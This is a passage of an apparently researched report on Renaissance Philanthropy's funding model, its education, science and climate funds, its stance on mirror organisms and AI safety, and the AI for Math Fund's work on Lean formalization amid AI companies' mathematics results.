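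Donors' records are more reliable but cover much less money. The Gates Foundation's *Renaissance Philanthropy Fund* (2025) lists a $3 million grant for AI coaching of teachers in Africa, and a second Gates Foundation entry lists $550,000 for work on mathematics teaching. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $250,000 for a training programme. These total $3.8 million, about 1.4% of what the organisation says it has raised for its own programmes. News reports such as Tech.eu's *Renaissance Philanthropy reshapes science funding with a new model for innovation* (2026) repeat the larger total, but this doesn't confirm it.

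### AI in schools

Garg told ChinaTalk that AI had improved much faster than people had applied it to social problems. In education, he found very few people who understood both the technology and how children learn. He said the leading AI companies talked about education but had no in-house teams that could help. Renaissance Philanthropy therefore set up its own engineering group. One recruit, Ralph Abboud, had a doctorate in machine learning but no background in education. After some time learning the subject, he was advising the organisation's education teams on what kinds of language model to build.

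The AI for Education programme, supported by the Walton Family Foundation, includes the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute (LEVI). LEVI's first goal was to double the rate at which middle-school pupils learn mathematics, for less than $1,000 per pupil. Garg chose the target because studies had found that frequent tutoring could produce gains of that size, but such tutoring costs too much to offer to everyone. In June 2025 he said that two of the seven teams were on track to potentially reach the goal. Two successes out of seven would be very good for such a hard problem, but Garg gave no test results and didn't say who was measuring progress.

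LEVI Literacy, which Renaissance Philanthropy launched in March 2026, aims to use AI tools to halve the number of struggling readers. The organisation's May 2026 announcement gives no deadline or definition of a struggling reader, so the goal is still less precise than the fund model requires. In 2025 Garg described one possible approach, in which a young child speaks into a device that checks for early signs of dyslexia or delayed language. A specialist could then help before the child fell behind. The programme is too new to have shown whether such tools improve reading.

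Garg also runs a competition for education tools that he started before joining Renaissance Philanthropy. The AI for Education programme includes CareerNet, a project on career advice. The separate Public Benefit Innovation Fund gives seed money and technical help to people trying to improve social services. This fund comes closest to addressing Kalil's complaint about agencies without research budgets.

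### Datasets, instruments and people for science

Renaissance Philanthropy and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology have put a version of Kalil's AlphaFold question to researchers. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Programs*, their joint call invited proposals for valuable new datasets that would support the government's AI for Science strategy, and the organisation has published the finalists. The call's success will depend on whether anyone pays to build the datasets and keep them up to date, which costs more than choosing good proposals.

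In February 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy published a "call to action" on autonomous science instruments, listed in its *Insights*. Kalil had raised a similar idea in 2024, suggesting that donors fund laboratories where robots run experiments, AI analyses the results and helps decide what to try next, and researchers supervise. He thought such a laboratory would typically cost a few million dollars, which a single donor could afford.

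The Open Source for Science Fund offers up to $250,000 for tools used in the life sciences and up to $1 million for widely used software libraries, with particular attention to whether AI systems can work with them. Volunteers and small teams maintain much of this software, and ordinary research grants suit them badly.

The Big if True Science accelerator (BiTS), which borrows heavily from DARPA, trains people to design and lead large research programmes. Participants learn to plan work for 10 to 15 laboratories or companies that could solve a problem together, then look for a donor or an agency to fund it. Their subjects have included machine consciousness and alternatives to rat poison. Earlier rounds involved ARIA and SPRIND, the British and German agencies for ambitious research, as well as Japan's Cabinet Office.

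Renaissance Philanthropy reported in August 2026 that former participants had gone on to run research challenges worth €40 million and to help start an automated materials laboratory at Google DeepMind. It said others were "collectively raising" more than $20 million, which does not make clear how much they had received. These are good careers, but the participants were already strong enough to win a place. To show what the training added, the organisation would need to compare them with similar applicants it rejected.

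The overseas partnerships also give Kalil access to agencies that are easier to influence than those at home. The organisation counted five government partnerships by May 2026, and several of the agencies it names are new bodies that want to learn how to run DARPA-style programmes. They are still working out their methods, unlike an agency that has been doing the same thing for 70 years.

### Climate, crime and the rest

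AI is only part of the portfolio. Of the 12 funds listed in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funds* in 2026, four concern climate or energy. One supports research on catastrophic climate risks such as the collapse of ice sheets, and a related initiative looks at ways to slow Arctic sea ice loss. The Chimaera Fund supports field demonstrations of natural underground hydrogen, with the goal of opening up the industry by 2030. The list also includes the AI for Math Fund, the related Mathlib Initiative, and a fund that helps skilled immigrants use overlooked visa routes.

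The organisation was still adding subjects in 2026. It began planning a housing fund in January, and in September Doleac announced in *What's next* (2026) that she was building a fund to reduce crime and violence. This range makes sense if the main product is a way of organising funds. Kalil and Garg also have to depend heavily on each field strategist's judgement, because no small central team can know all these subjects well.

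### Mirror organisms and AI safety

Renaissance Philanthropy's clearest public safety limit appears in a November 2025 post titled "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". A mirror organism would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. Nobody can make one yet, but 38 researchers warned in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* says that the scientists could think of no beneficial use for such bacteria and recommended preventing their creation.

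The organisation gives up little by refusing, since mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away and interest in them is mostly academic. But this is also the best time to refuse, before laboratories and careers depend on the work. Decisions about earlier steps will be harder, because individual mirror molecules have legitimate scientific uses, but some of the research on them could also bring mirror bacteria closer.

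None of Renaissance Philanthropy's funds directly addresses AI safety or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), and the organisation appears to have published no comparable limit on AI research. Its closest link to alignment is through the Alignment Project, a British government research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million in February 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that Renaissance Philanthropy supports the administration of the grant.

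The institute also names Renaissance Philanthropy as a partner in the project, which has £27 million in total funding. But UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the institute itself chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications, with the help of expert reviewers. It doesn't say whether Renaissance Philanthropy contributed any money of its own.

BiTS comes closer to AI safety in one area, biosecurity. In August 2026, with support from Coefficient Giving, it opened a round for people planning defences against engineered pathogens. The programme is for 10 to 14 people, and its topics include air disinfection, protective equipment, testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and building safeguards that block requests for such help. The AI topics concern misuse, which is only one part of AI safety.

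The gap is a little surprising, given Kalil's earlier advice on getting government money for AI safety. He may think other funders already cover the subject, or he may not have found the right strategist and anchor donor. Either way, his organisation has done far more to spread the use of AI than to study its risks.

### Objections to donor-led science

Even at its most successful, private giving is small compared with public research budgets. When Schneider asked Garg about proposed cuts at the National Institutes of Health, Garg said, "There's no world in which philanthropy fills the gap." He put federal spending on research and development at about $200 billion a year. Renaissance Philanthropy has raised an average of $134 million a year for its own programmes, less than a tenth of 1% of the federal total.

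Schneider then asked why Garg didn't spend all his time in Washington, trying to make it 5% more likely that Congress would add $10 billion a year for science. Even that small a change in the odds would be worth an expected $500 million a year, almost as much as Renaissance Philanthropy says it mobilised in two years. But the 5% was only Schneider's illustration, and one more advocate might make no difference.

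Garg agreed that advocacy brings high returns and said he still does some. He chose philanthropy because other groups were already lobbying for science, while very few were trying to bring in new donors. He also argued that privately funded projects can show the government what to try next, and said that a Senate proposal on using AI to speed up science echoed ideas he had funded. His first argument is persuasive if the donors are new. The second fits Kalil's view of how policy spreads, but the similarity between the proposal and Garg's projects doesn't establish who influenced whom.

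Others doubt that philanthropy needs another intermediary. *How a New Philanthropy Advisory Firm Aims to Drive Science and Tech* describes a field already crowded with advisers and intermediaries, many of which are themselves funded by donations. Garg argues that most donors couldn't build the same expertise more cheaply. Without published fees or independent results, donors can't easily check that claim.

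A related argument concerns whether rich people should build new institutions at all. Kalil likes to cite the Renaissance patrons and the early Rockefeller Foundation. Matthew Bregman disputed a similar comparison in *Billionaires Can Build by Supporting Dedicated Changemakers* (2026), a letter to the Stanford Social Innovation Review that answered an essay by Sarah Cone and did not discuss Renaissance Philanthropy. He wrote that nineteenth-century tycoons founded universities and hospitals when a largely farming country was industrialising and needed new institutions to serve a growing population. Garg thinks the present is another such moment, because the old system of funding American science has been so badly disrupted that the same institutions are unlikely to sustain it.

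The fund model also gives donors a veto, because even a problem with an excellent thesis and a first-rate strategist gets no fund if no rich person wants to pay for it. Kalil could fairly answer that Congress neglects important problems too, and that a fund with several donors depends less on one person's tastes. However, voters can remove members of Congress but not donors. That lack of accountability matters more for research on intervening in the Arctic climate, which could affect people in many countries, than for software that helps children learn fractions.

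### Money from AI companies

By late 2026, the amount of money available for philanthropy was about to grow enormously. In October, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, calculated that the stake would be worth $100 billion if the company went public at a valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and OpenAI's foundation holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion. If Anthropic's fund spent $100 billion evenly over 20 years, it would pay out $5 billion a year, about 37 times what Renaissance Philanthropy has been raising each year for its own programmes.

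Kalil anticipated this in May, when he said there had "never been more capital available" for the world's biggest problems but too few institutions could use it well. His organisation has spent two years preparing to be one that can. But these fortunes are still mostly in shares, and neither company has said it will give through Renaissance Philanthropy.

Garg says his model works poorly for donors who have already decided what to fund, and the new donors may include some of these. Olson notes that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism. People who have thought for years about where money does the most good may already have their own priorities and advisers. The model may suit the many employees who have become rich quickly and have no such plans.

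Money from AI companies would also raise the question of what donors might get in return, as Schmidt's support for government staff did. OpenAI says that its alignment grant doesn't influence how the UK AI Security Institute chooses projects. That separation would be harder to maintain in a fund that Renaissance Philanthropy ran itself, with an AI company as the anchor donor. The money would carry a political risk too, because the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, and a former official attacked the giving priorities of people at Anthropic after the company announced its fund.

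Biosecurity may be an early test of Kalil's view that good plans are scarcer than money. Renaissance Philanthropy expects funders to put hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly billions, into the field over the next few years, but cites a count of fewer than 200 people working full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. Participants in the new BiTS round are due to present their plans to donors and government agencies in February 2027.

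## The AI for Math Fund, from December 2024

In December 2024, seven months after it opened, Renaissance Philanthropy launched a fund to help mathematicians use AI. The first $9.2 million came from XTX Markets, billionaire Alex Gerko's algorithmic trading firm. Kalil ultimately wanted a "copilot" for mathematicians, like the assistants programmers already had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024). He thought it could help researchers, or the AI itself, make new discoveries. AI companies have since made many such discoveries with their own models, so the fund is a good test of whether a donor can predict what a field will need.

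### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which is slow and lets errors through. A proof assistant is a program that can check a proof once someone has written it in a language precise enough for a computer. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A small program at its core, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. The kernel can have bugs, and its developers reported one in August 2026, but other programs can check the same proof independently, as de Moura explained in *Lean* (2026).

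Lean on its own contains little mathematics. For example, it defines whole numbers but not prime numbers (*Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software*, 2025). Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, contains the definition of a prime and a proof that 2 is prime, which anyone working on primes can import. By July 2026 Mathlib had 133,810 definitions, 281,979 theorems and 772 contributors, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026).

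Formalization means rewriting ordinary mathematics in this form, and autoformalization means having AI do it. The translation can go wrong even when the code looks right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the Imperial College mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A hurried translator might write:

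```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean will still compile it, because it is well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it. A mistranslation that happened to be true would be worse, because Lean would then certify a proof of something the mathematician never meant to claim.

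### Open tools, reasoning and verified code

Renaissance Philanthropy says mathematics needs tools, datasets and training that no single university or company has the incentive to produce. The fund therefore pays for reliable open-source software, collections of proofs and problems, courses and textbooks, and a few riskier research ideas. Grantees must make all their code, data and results freely available.

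Kalil said in the launch announcement that combining AI with mathematics could also improve AI systems' reasoning and their ability to produce verifiable code. Proof checkers can help train reasoning because they mark a model's work automatically. A developer can have a model attempt an enormous number of proofs and reward the ones that pass, without paying mathematicians to read them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean and Mathlib to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

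Lean is also a programming language, so people can use it to prove that a program has a particular property. A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing tries only some. Microsoft has used Lean to verify cryptographic code in its products.

A proof about a program guarantees only the property that someone wrote down. If a programmer proves only that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order, the program could still ignore its input and return an empty list. The programmer must also prove that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Even then, the hardware could fail or the program could be too slow to use. Most of what people want from an AI system is much harder to state. Nobody knows how to write "never misleads the user" as a theorem, so verified code could make the software around an AI system more secure without showing that the system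 itself will behave well.

When Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI, readers argued about whether advancing AI for mathematics is desirable. One doubted it, because it might speed up automated AI research and draw mathematically gifted people into making AI more capable. Another replied that plans for AI with provable safety guarantees depend on such tools, and that they seemed a better investment than most general improvements in AI. Neither could say how much difference this fund would make, and it is small compared with what AI companies spend on the same abilities.

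### From $9.2 million to $31.5 million

The fund received 280 applications. XTX doubled its contribution because so many of them were good, according to the University of Cambridge, where two researchers won a grant. In September 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy awarded $18 million to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each. In *AI for Math fund projects*, a discussion among Lean users, Morrison (2025) counted 17 projects that mentioned Lean in their summaries. Other grantees then pointed out that they planned to use it too.

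Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million from the partnership in March 2026, bringing the total to $31.5 million. (The press release is mistakenly dated 5 March 2025, but it describes the September 2025 grants and gives a deadline in March 2026.) Of the new money, $10.5 million was for a second round of large grants and $3 million was for small grants and field-building. Applicants can ask for up to $100,000 in seed money at any time. In summer 2026, the fund also offered students seven ten-week placements with existing grantees.

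Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* gave August 2026 as the date for second-round decisions, but the organisation does not appear to have published the winners by early December. The first round took eight months from the application deadline to the awards, and its grants last up to two years. That is quick for academic funding but slow compared with progress in AI. Second-round applicants had to submit their ideas in March 2026, before the year's biggest results in AI mathematics.

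### A database with a billion facts

The grant that best fits the thesis went to David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia. Roe and Sutherland are managing editors of the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory. Much of it concerns objects like elliptic curves, equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b that number theorists study for their solutions in fractions. The LMFDB contains more than a billion concrete statements, while Mathlib had roughly 100,000 results when the project began, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*.

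The team is writing formal definitions of the objects in the database, starting with the labels that identify them, and does not plan to prove a billion statements in Lean. It also plans to write commands that let a Lean user search the LMFDB and import a fact as an assertion not yet proved in Lean. The user can then continue the main argument and later prove only the imported facts it needs. Roe argues that this saves a lot of work, because anyone searching for a proof, human or AI, may want to consider exponentially more facts than the finished proof requires. However, a proof remains incomplete while it relies on an unproved import.

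Sutherland's example comes from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles had an argument based on the number 3 and could switch to 5 for elliptic curves where it failed, but he had to know that both wouldn't fail for any curve he needed to cover. Any curve where both failed would correspond to a point with rational coordinates on another curve, X₀(15). X₀(15) has only finitely many such points, and none of them corresponds to a curve Wiles needed to cover. Mathematicians already knew this, and computer algebra software can easily confirm it. But Sutherland says that nobody could realistically prove it with pencil and paper, and it may not be easy to formalize.

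So far the team has mostly done groundwork. Its plan, *Lean–LMFDB bridge*, covers number fields, elliptic curves and modular forms, and is still a rough draft. In January 2026 David Ang, who works on the elliptic curves, gave a talk on how to state in Lean the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem about these curves (Ang, *A blueprint for the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture in Lean*). The grant paid for a workshop in Norwich in the summer, and MIT's *Bridging the LMFDB and Lean* announces another for January 2027. The team does not seem to have released a finished search tool.

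### Letting other software do the algebra

Anton Leykin of Georgia Tech and colleagues at three other universities are connecting Lean to Macaulay2, a program that mathematicians use for heavy algebra. The project relies on the fact that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose that x + y = 3 and xy = 2, and someone wants to prove that x² + y² = 5. They can do it with a single identity:

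x² + y² − 5 = (x + y + 3)(x + y − 3) − 2(xy − 2)

Since x + y − 3 and xy − 2 are both zero, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the left. The difficult part is finding the multipliers, here (x + y + 3) and −2. A person can find them for two short equations but not for dozens of long ones, so Macaulay2 would search for them. Lean then only has to multiply out the right-hand side and check that it matches the left. A bug in Macaulay2 might waste the user's time, but it could not make Lean accept a false theorem.

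*Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (2026) explains that it makes sense to search outside Lean because mathematicians had already formalized the theory behind these searches, but in a form that Lean could not use for computation. The planned interface would also let Macaulay2 users turn their own computer-assisted proofs into Lean, with some help from AI, according to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025).

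Part of this already exists. *DSLean* (2026), which appeared five months after the awards, presents a Lean command that sends this kind of problem to Macaulay2 and turns the answer into a Lean proof. The command also reports when the claim is false. It is unclear whether the grant paid for any of that work. If it did not, someone built a useful piece of the project without the fund, which weakens the argument that such work lacks a sponsor.

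### Gerko's $10 million and the Mathlib Initiative

In July 2025 Gerko gave another $10 million, separately from the fund. Half went to Lean FRO, to make Lean easier to use with ordinary language, and half went to Mathlib through a new Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy (Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). Lean FRO, like Renaissance Philanthropy, is connected to Kalil. It is one of the focused research organisations under Convergent Research, which he chaired as of December 2024.

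Mathlib depended on volunteers to review every contribution, which limited how fast it could grow. The Mathlib Initiative pays professional reviewers and aims to respond within a week in 90% of review rounds. Outsiders could check this goal much more easily than most of Renaissance Philanthropy's goals. Mathlib had over 1.9 million lines when the initiative planned its first year, which began in October 2025, and over two million by November 2026. The growth looks modest, but reviewers also have to keep poor code out.

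In July 2026 the initiative and Lean FRO took on a more experimental project, a library called Tau Ceti. AI systems write all of its code, and people set and review the plans. Its organisers want AI companies and researchers to put more of their formal mathematics into one open collection that others can reuse.

### Have AI companies overtaken the grantees?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten open problems in mathematics for about $2,000 of computing, and supplied a Lean certificate for each (The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). The average AI for Math grant is about 300 times that amount. The following month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena found that about 45% came with some Lean code.

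OpenAI then posted six papers, dated 4 December, arguing against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure as the standard sphere. A single counterexample would disprove it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report records that Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of one. OpenAI also argues in the papers that there are infinitely many other counterexamples.

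Kalil's copilot now exists for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he was probably the worst student on his Lean course in autumn 2025. He and a colleague began formalizing their papers with AI the following February and had two in Lean within a month. He now has Lean check one part of a long proof before he builds on it. More than a dozen people in his field have verified papers the same way.

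This is awkward for a grant to EPFL in Switzerland. Maryna Viazovska, who won a Fields Medal for her work on packing spheres, and two colleagues are developing open tools to translate whole research papers into Lean (EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025)). In February 2026, four months after EPFL announced the grant, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Viazovska's sphere-packing results. Companies are also releasing some open resources, such as a benchmark for formalizing advanced mathematics that Meta published in October.

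The sphere-packing episode also supports the other side. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report that mathematicians who were already formalizing the theorem tried to clean up the company's code, then decided it was easier to discard it and start again with AI's help. Avigad and colleagues also expect little lasting value from Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody doubted the theorem and the code is hard to reuse. They argue that mathematicians need a large, well-made library that people and AI systems can build on. They have a stake in this, since they have spent years on this kind of work and Buzzard has received money from both Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX. But they welcome AI and praise some of the companies' results that other mathematicians went on to use.

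How much a Lean certificate establishes also depends on shared definitions. Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. When the code does state the result, someone still has to check that the statement means what the paper says. That is much easier if its terms come from Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have reviewed. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, many of them not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups.

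A smaller result from October gives the best evidence that mathematicians reuse this work. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) proves a theorem about number systems built from the square root of a negative number. The theorem's Lean statement uses only Mathlib definitions, while the proof uses code from Tau Ceti and several inequalities unchanged from OpenAI's release. So some company code is reusable, at least when it fits with a common library.

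The companies' dependence on Mathlib is a better argument for Gerko's separate gift than for the 29 grants. Volunteers had been building Mathlib since 2017, before the fund existed. Companies also have some reason to pay for shared tools. Amazon gave Lean FRO its largest-ever donation in July 2026, and the AI company Harmonic has also contributed. Companies seem to have put less effort into settling definitions and making code readable, so the LMFDB project still looks worthwhile. The case for funding another autoformalization tool is weaker and now rests mainly on openness, since Taylor's method requires a commercial model that its owner could withdraw or make more expensive.

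### Simons and Imperial

By autumn 2026 many mathematicians were more worried about what AI companies were doing with AI tools than about a shortage of them. In the Leiden Declaration, issued in June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, mathematicians accused the companies of using published research without consent and bypassing peer review. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026)).

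On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a longstanding funder of mathematics that had also supported Lean FRO, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. It will pay for workshops, conferences and other work to help mathematicians assess AI-assisted results and agree on standards for reviewing them. The total, which includes AI tools and computing as well as money, is about half that of the AI for Math Fund. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), OpenAI is contributing $5 million, and the partners have not said how the rest divides between Anthropic and the foundation.

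The Simons programme addresses the current shortage of people with time to understand what AI tools produce. The AI for Math Fund was not designed for this problem, since in 2024 it was reasonable to think that mathematicians lacked good tools. The foundation, not OpenAI or Anthropic, will oversee the Simons awards, which matters because the companies have a stake in how mathematicians judge their work. Renaissance Philanthropy could fund similar work in its second round, since its field-building category is broad enough.

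On 27 October, Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) announced that XTX would also fund a Langlands Lab under Buzzard. The Langlands program, around which the LMFDB's editors organised their database, is a search for deep connections between number theory and other fields. The lab aims to produce new results with Lean proofs, papers that other mathematicians can follow, and free interactive tools for exploring difficult arguments.

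XTX gave the Imperial grant directly, and it is several times larger than the AI for Math Fund's $1 million maximum. Garg has said that donors who already know what they want to support don't need one of his funds. After two years of funding AI mathematics, XTX may have become such a donor. Renaissance Philanthropy had earlier supported Buzzard's work on Lean at Imperial, but neither organisation has said whether that influenced XTX's choice.
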